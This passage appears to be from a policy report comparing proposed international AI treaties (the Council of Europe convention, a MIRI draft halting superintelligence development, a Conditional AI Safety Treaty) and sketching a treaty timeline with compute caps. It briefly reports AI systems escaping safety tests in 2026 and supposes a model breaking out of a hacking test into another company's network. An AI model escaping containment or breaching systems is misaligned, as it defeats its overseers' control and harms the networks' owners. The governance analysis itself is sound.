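The postponement also weakens the reviews. When the 2028 evaluation falls due on 2 August, the rules for stand-alone systems will have applied for only eight months, and those for AI built into products will take effect that same day. A treaty could avoid this by counting the time to each review from the day a rule starts to apply. It could also require the reviewers to publish an opinion on any unscheduled change, including its possible effects on safety, before governments vote on it. Governments could still postpone a rule for political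 reasons.

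## Judging the AI treaties and proposals by these steps

Governments have negotiated one binding international treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the European Union. Researchers have drafted several stricter treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues put forward in their review of earlier proposals, would let development continue under audit.

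| | Council of Europe convention | MIRI draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule | AI must respect human rights, with no fixed limits | No training above 10²⁴ operations, and approval needed above 10²² | Audits of every model above a compute threshold |
| Exemption | Most research, and national defence | Safety tests and narrow applications that a technical body approves | None for an international research institute |
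| Review | Reports by each party, the first within two years | Tests by the technical body, and a conference every three years | Audits during each model's development |
| Route to change | Every party must accept an amendment | The US and China must agree | National AI safety institutes revise the threshold |
| Exit | Three to four months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and loss of large chip clusters | Not specified |

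### The Council of Europe convention

The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires parties to ensure that public authorities' use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party may apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

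Article 3 of the convention excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception is better than the one in the EU's AI Act because it depends on what a test could do, not on where the developer meant to run it. A hacking test on a badly isolated network could fall under the convention before anything escaped. Even then, the government would have only general duties to manage the risk, and no article would require it to stop the test.

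Article 13 calls on parties to enable, "as appropriate", supervised environments for developing and testing AI, so a government that never sets up a sandbox does not break any rule.

Article 16 is the most precautionary part of the treaty. It requires parties to identify and reduce risks, and to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government decides which uses those are, and it can comply by assessing the need for a ban and banning nothing. The duty to assess bans covers only uses, so it would not apply to a model that is dangerous to train.

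Under Articles 23 and 24, a conference of the parties meets when necessary or when a majority of them requests it. Each party reports on its own measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. The convention creates no scientific panel, although the conference may suggest ways to bring in experts. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a single government can block any change.

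The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count toward the three. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it could not have entered into force by December 2026 even if four more governments had ratified the day after the October count.

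The convention follows the framework-first approach, and its preamble allows for later instruments on specific issues. But the convention names none and sets no dates for negotiating them, so it is open to Matz-Lück's objection that governments may treat vague duties as their only obligations. It may well protect people from unfair decisions by public authorities, but it was not written to prevent a catastrophe. A drafter who wants a precautionary treaty can take little from it beyond the exception for risky tests.

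### The MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to open all its code and data to inspection, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues set the cap slightly below what was used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

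A limit on hardware supports the limit on training. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a cheat who stayed just under the hardware limit would need about a week at full speed to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

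Better training methods would shorten that wait, because they let developers do more with the compute that any cap allows. If efficiency tripled each year, the two-year wait would shrink to eight months after one year and to less than three months after two. Scher and colleagues worry even more about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which is almost two years of average progress.

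The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across many small scattered clusters, and faster AI chips. Parties could not fund, publish or teach work that the treaty's technical body had classed as prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

#### Exemptions and changes

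The technical body could exempt safety tests, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work it considers safe, even above the cap. An international body would grant these exemptions, a clear improvement on the whaling convention. However, the draft sets no limit on the size of an exempted run.

An executive council would supervise the technical body. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. If waiting would be dangerous, the technical body's director-general could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

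The cap would therefore stay in place if the two governments disagreed about loosening it, but if they disagreed about an emergency cut, the old, looser limit would return after a month. A precautionary treaty should keep the stricter limit in both cases. A drafter could fix this by keeping an emergency cut in force until both governments agreed to lift it.

The technical body would test models trained between the two thresholds to see whether the limits still fit. The parties would also hold a review conference every three years. Three years is nine doublings at a four-month doubling time, but the treaty is meant to stop most of that growth, so the regular tests matter much more than the conference. The tests would be for detecting danger, though, and nobody would be assigned to measure what was lost because of the halt.

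#### How the halt would end

The agreement has no expiry date, and its articles contain no condition for relaxing its restrictions. In their discussion of the draft, Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions: researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agree that their methods work on superintelligence, governments have strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project does the development.

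The condition on alignment may be impossible to meet under the halt. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in more capable systems, which the treaty would forbid anyone to build. Researchers could build a long record on weaker models without learning whether their methods work on stronger ones. The treaty would need a way to test those methods in small steps above the cap, under strict containment, and the power to exempt safety tests could provide one.

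A state could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, the other parties could still act against it, using military force as a last resort. These terms address the weakness in Finke's proposal, under which a government could prepare in secret and give only four months' notice. They would also make some governments unwilling to join.

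#### What has changed since 2025

Scher and colleagues warned that delay could make their plan unworkable. Their draft mainly restricts training because, in August 2025, running existing models did not seem to advance AI research much. They wrote that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use too. METR's finding that AI probably explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that this point is close or has passed. A 2027 version would need rules on how companies may use their existing models, and inspectors would find those rules much harder to check than limits on training.

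### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues would regulate every civilian or military model above a compute threshold, but they do not specify a figure. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise it. Auditors from these institutes or other public bodies would examine each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Other auditors, possibly private, would check whether the company protects its models from theft and manages risk properly. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause.

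Of the three, this plan moves most quickly from evidence to action, because the people who see the test results also decide whether a pause is needed. It also avoids a fixed judgment about how dangerous AI is. If the models are safe and the tests can show it, development continues.

The proposal is inconsistent about who bears the burden of proof when tests are inconclusive. It says the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But it also says the pause follows if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on them. With today's tests, the first reading comes close to a ban and the second could permit almost everything, so a drafter has to choose one and state the standard of proof.

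The institutes may also disagree. Each could probably do full examinations only of its own country's models, because the work needs security clearance, so the others would have to accept its results. China had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations doing similar work. A government could press its own institute to pass a national champion's model. The proposal suggests an international body might inspect data centres, and it would be sensible to let that body repeat some of the model audits too.

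The proposal has no terms for ending a pause, settling a dispute or leaving the treaty. The omission is understandable in a short list of recommendations, but the whaling moratorium went wrong on those clauses.

### Letting one international project do the restricted work

Several proposals forbid companies and governments to train large models but let a single international laboratory do so. Scholefield and colleagues describe three:

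| Proposal | Who may train the largest models | From what level | Absolute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolga Bilge | Joint AI Safety Laboratory | 10²³ operations | Above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | Multinational AGI Consortium | 10²⁴ operations | None listed |
| Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues | International joint AI lab | Above "tolerable" risk | Above "unacceptable" risk, until adequate controls exist |

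The best argument for such a laboratory is that its staff could learn by studying stronger systems directly, as Bostrom thinks safety research requires, without a rival forcing them to hurry. States that joined could share the results, which gives them a reason to give up their own programmes. Other researchers add that an interesting laboratory might attract skilled people to the treaty's institutions.

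The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues excludes any such exemption without giving a reason, but earlier steps provide two good ones. A dangerous experiment does not become safer because several governments own it, so the laboratory would need the same containment and stopping rules as anyone else. The body that runs the laboratory would also find it hard to inspect it impartially, just as a regulator who has picked a firm for a sandbox is slow to report that the firm has failed.

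If the laboratory succeeded, whoever ran it would control a more capable AI than anyone else had. Member states might withdraw and take their scientists' knowledge home. Finke rated a single project low on preserving sovereignty for this kind of reason.

These objections do not rule out a joint laboratory, but they suggest opening one late. Scher and colleagues list a monitored global project among the possible conditions for ending the halt, and by then the treaty's inspectors would have had years of practice. If drafters want a laboratory from the start, they should have a separate body audit it and cap the size of its training runs, as Bilge does.

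### Objections and replies

#### Inspectors could not verify it

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors stay at declared sites and monitor power use and network traffic. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run.

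The draft's challenge inspections let inspectors visit a suspected secret site within 24 hours, but the executive council must approve each one by consensus, so China or the United States could block any inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote to stop it, and an AI treaty should copy that rule. Without it, the parties would depend on spies, satellites and the whistleblowers to whom the draft offers asylum.

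Restrictions on research are even harder to check. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies and think a much smaller group is critical to progress, so interviews and employment checks could cover many of them. But they concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few people with ordinary computers. Verifying large training runs therefore looks feasible, but some banned research would probably go undetected.

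#### It would give up too much

The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing AI and develop narrow systems, but acknowledges that the treaty would still mean forgoing valuable capabilities and would hurt industry and financial markets. If general-purpose AI would speed up medicine, a halt lasting decades would also lead to more deaths, as Bostrom argues.

This drawback is a strong objection to an open-ended halt, but a much weaker one to the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which stops only models that fail. The only adequate defense of an open-ended halt is that the danger is large enough to justify it, and people disagree about how probable that danger is.

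#### The risk is overstated

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents therefore put the chance below 10%. LeCun sees the escapes of July 2026 mainly as engineering failures, not as signs of an existential risk.

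In the worked example, the best choice depends heavily on the estimated chance of danger. A trial that catches 80% of dangers is worth running when that chance is between about 0.24% and 3.9%, but at 10% a ban is better. At 10%, the expected gain from the trial is 0.9 × 0.9 × 90 = 72.9 and the expected loss with no detection is 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000, so the trial breaks even only if it misses no more than about 7% of dangers. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore favour a halt until tests catch more than about 93% of dangers, while someone who puts it at 2% should favour audits straight away.

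The numbers in the example are invented, but the pattern would hold for other numbers. The two camps could agree on better tests even if they never agreed on the risk. A sceptic who puts the risk far below 1% would still see testing as a waste, and the argument for any of these treaties fails for that person.

#### It would concentrate power

The MIRI draft would let two governments rewrite the agreement for everyone. Other parties could attend review conferences and recommend changes, but could not vote. The treaty would also give states new reasons to track researchers and watch data centres.

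Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They may be right, but they compare the draft only with having no treaty. A council could include several middle powers without becoming slow, as long as no single member could veto an inspection or an emergency cut.

#### States outside could carry on

According to Scher and colleagues, an American pause without China would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimates a shorter gap for December 2026, with the best Chinese model that anyone can download about three months behind the best closed models. Scher and colleagues think a joint American and Chinese halt would gain perhaps two years if nobody enforced it in other countries.

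The treaty's parties would first deny outsiders chips and the machines to make them, then impose sanctions, and finally sabotage or attack the outsiders' facilities. Similar trade restrictions worked under the ozone treaty. Military force is far more dangerous. The parties would agree not to treat a strike under the treaty as aggression, but a state that never joined would not be bound by that agreement and might strike back. The threat of force would be least credible against a country with nuclear weapons.

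#### Governments will not agree

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with hotlines, shared information about data centres and advance notice of large training runs. Scholefield and colleagues expect people to act only after visible harm, so they want companies to report incidents, which would let the public see the evidence. Diplomacy in late 2026 gives their prediction some support.

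### Where governments stood in December 2026

On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of the most advanced AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. Their statement referred to AI systems that had escaped safety tests and broken into real systems. It asked for:

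- mandatory testing before release, with outside experts who have enough access to judge the risks
- common standards and shared reports of serious incidents
- a possible new international body to set standards, check compliance and call states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds

The last of these would be a trigger review in which governments take part. The statement sets no default limit on development and is not binding. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, so the signatories do not include most of the countries that could build the systems in question.

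In the United States, the main step was the voluntary White House safety accord of September. France pursued a separate agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

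On 23 November, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China are both in the G20, so it is a better way to reach them than a statement they have already declined to sign.

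These initiatives all include outside testing or checks and the sharing of information about incidents, which Casper and Bommasani would both support. They include almost nothing about what happens after a bad result. Guterres's deadline also leaves very little time to agree on a binding text. The Council of Europe's convention, which requires far less of governments, received its first ratification 20 months after it opened for signature. Governments could plausibly reach a political agreement within a year, but they could not plausibly have a treaty in force by then unless they apply its main limits provisionally from the day they sign.

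### A sample timeline for a draft treaty

The following timeline illustrates one way of combining the design steps into rules. The numbers are invented, except for the 93%, which comes from the calculation above.

- **Default rule.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The cap falls by a factor of about 1.7 every six months, which cancels out a threefold yearly gain in efficiency.
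- **Exemption.** An international body may permit contained safety experiments above the cap, each with a fixed ceiling, an end date and a stopping rule.
- **Review.** Independent reviewers report every six months. A review is clean if no developer had a containment failure, no model showed a listed dangerous ability, and testers found at least 93% of the faults that reviewers had hidden in practice models.
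- **Loosening.** After two clean reviews in a row, the cap triples two months later unless two thirds of the parties vote against it. The count then starts again.
- **Tightening.** After a serious incident, the head of the treaty body may cut the cap tenfold at once and suspend use of the model involved. The cut lasts until a full review withdraws it or two clean reviews begin to loosen it.
- **Deadlock.** If three years pass without two clean reviews or a confirmed danger, the cap continues for one year at a time, and only if more than half the parties vote to keep it.
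- **Exit.** A state may leave on 12 months' notice, after which members stop selling it advanced chips.

The next table gives the largest training run the treaty would allow, measured in operations at the efficiency of the first day.

| Month | Reassuring evidence | Alarming evidence | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 4 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 14 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
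| 20 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 26 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 32 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 38 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵, or no cap if the vote fails |

In the scenario with reassuring evidence, the reviews in months 6 and 12 are clean, so the cap triples in month 14 and again in months 26 and 38. By month 38, developers can achieve what would have taken 27 times the original cap. The cap is back at 10²⁵ operations because it is also cut regularly to offset gains in efficiency. A treaty with a fixed cap would have allowed the same growth without anyone checking whether it was safe.

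**Alarming evidence.** In month 4, a model breaks out of a hacking test and enters another company's network. The developer stops all work with the model that day, and the treaty body cuts the cap. In month 6, the reviewers confirm that the model got past competent defences. The developer repairs the fault, and the reviews in months 12 and 18 are clean, so the treaty body starts loosening the cap in month 20. The cap returns to nearly its original level in month 32. If the reviewers had found in month 6 that the alarm was false, the mistake would have held developers back for two months.

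In the deadlock scenario, the reviewers cannot agree in month 6 on whether the hidden faults resemble real ones, so they cannot call the review clean. They disagree again in month 12, and the treaty body pays for an experiment to settle the question. Safety experiments continue under the exemption, but the results stay unclear. In month 36 the parties vote. If seven of ten want to keep the cap, it stays for another year. If only four do, it ends, so a minority cannot preserve it indefinitely, as a minority can in the whaling commission.

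The cap would still loosen if efficiency improved faster than planned. If efficiency grew 5.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the cap would allow about six times as much after three years of deadlock as it did on the first day. The reviewers would therefore need the power to correct the schedule of cuts without a vote.

Real governments would be more likely to change the voting rules than any other part, since the United States and China would probably each insist on a veto. A drafter who has to compromise should accept a veto over loosening, which would make the treaty slower to respond to good news, but refuse one over emergency cuts, which would let the country where the accident happened cancel the response.
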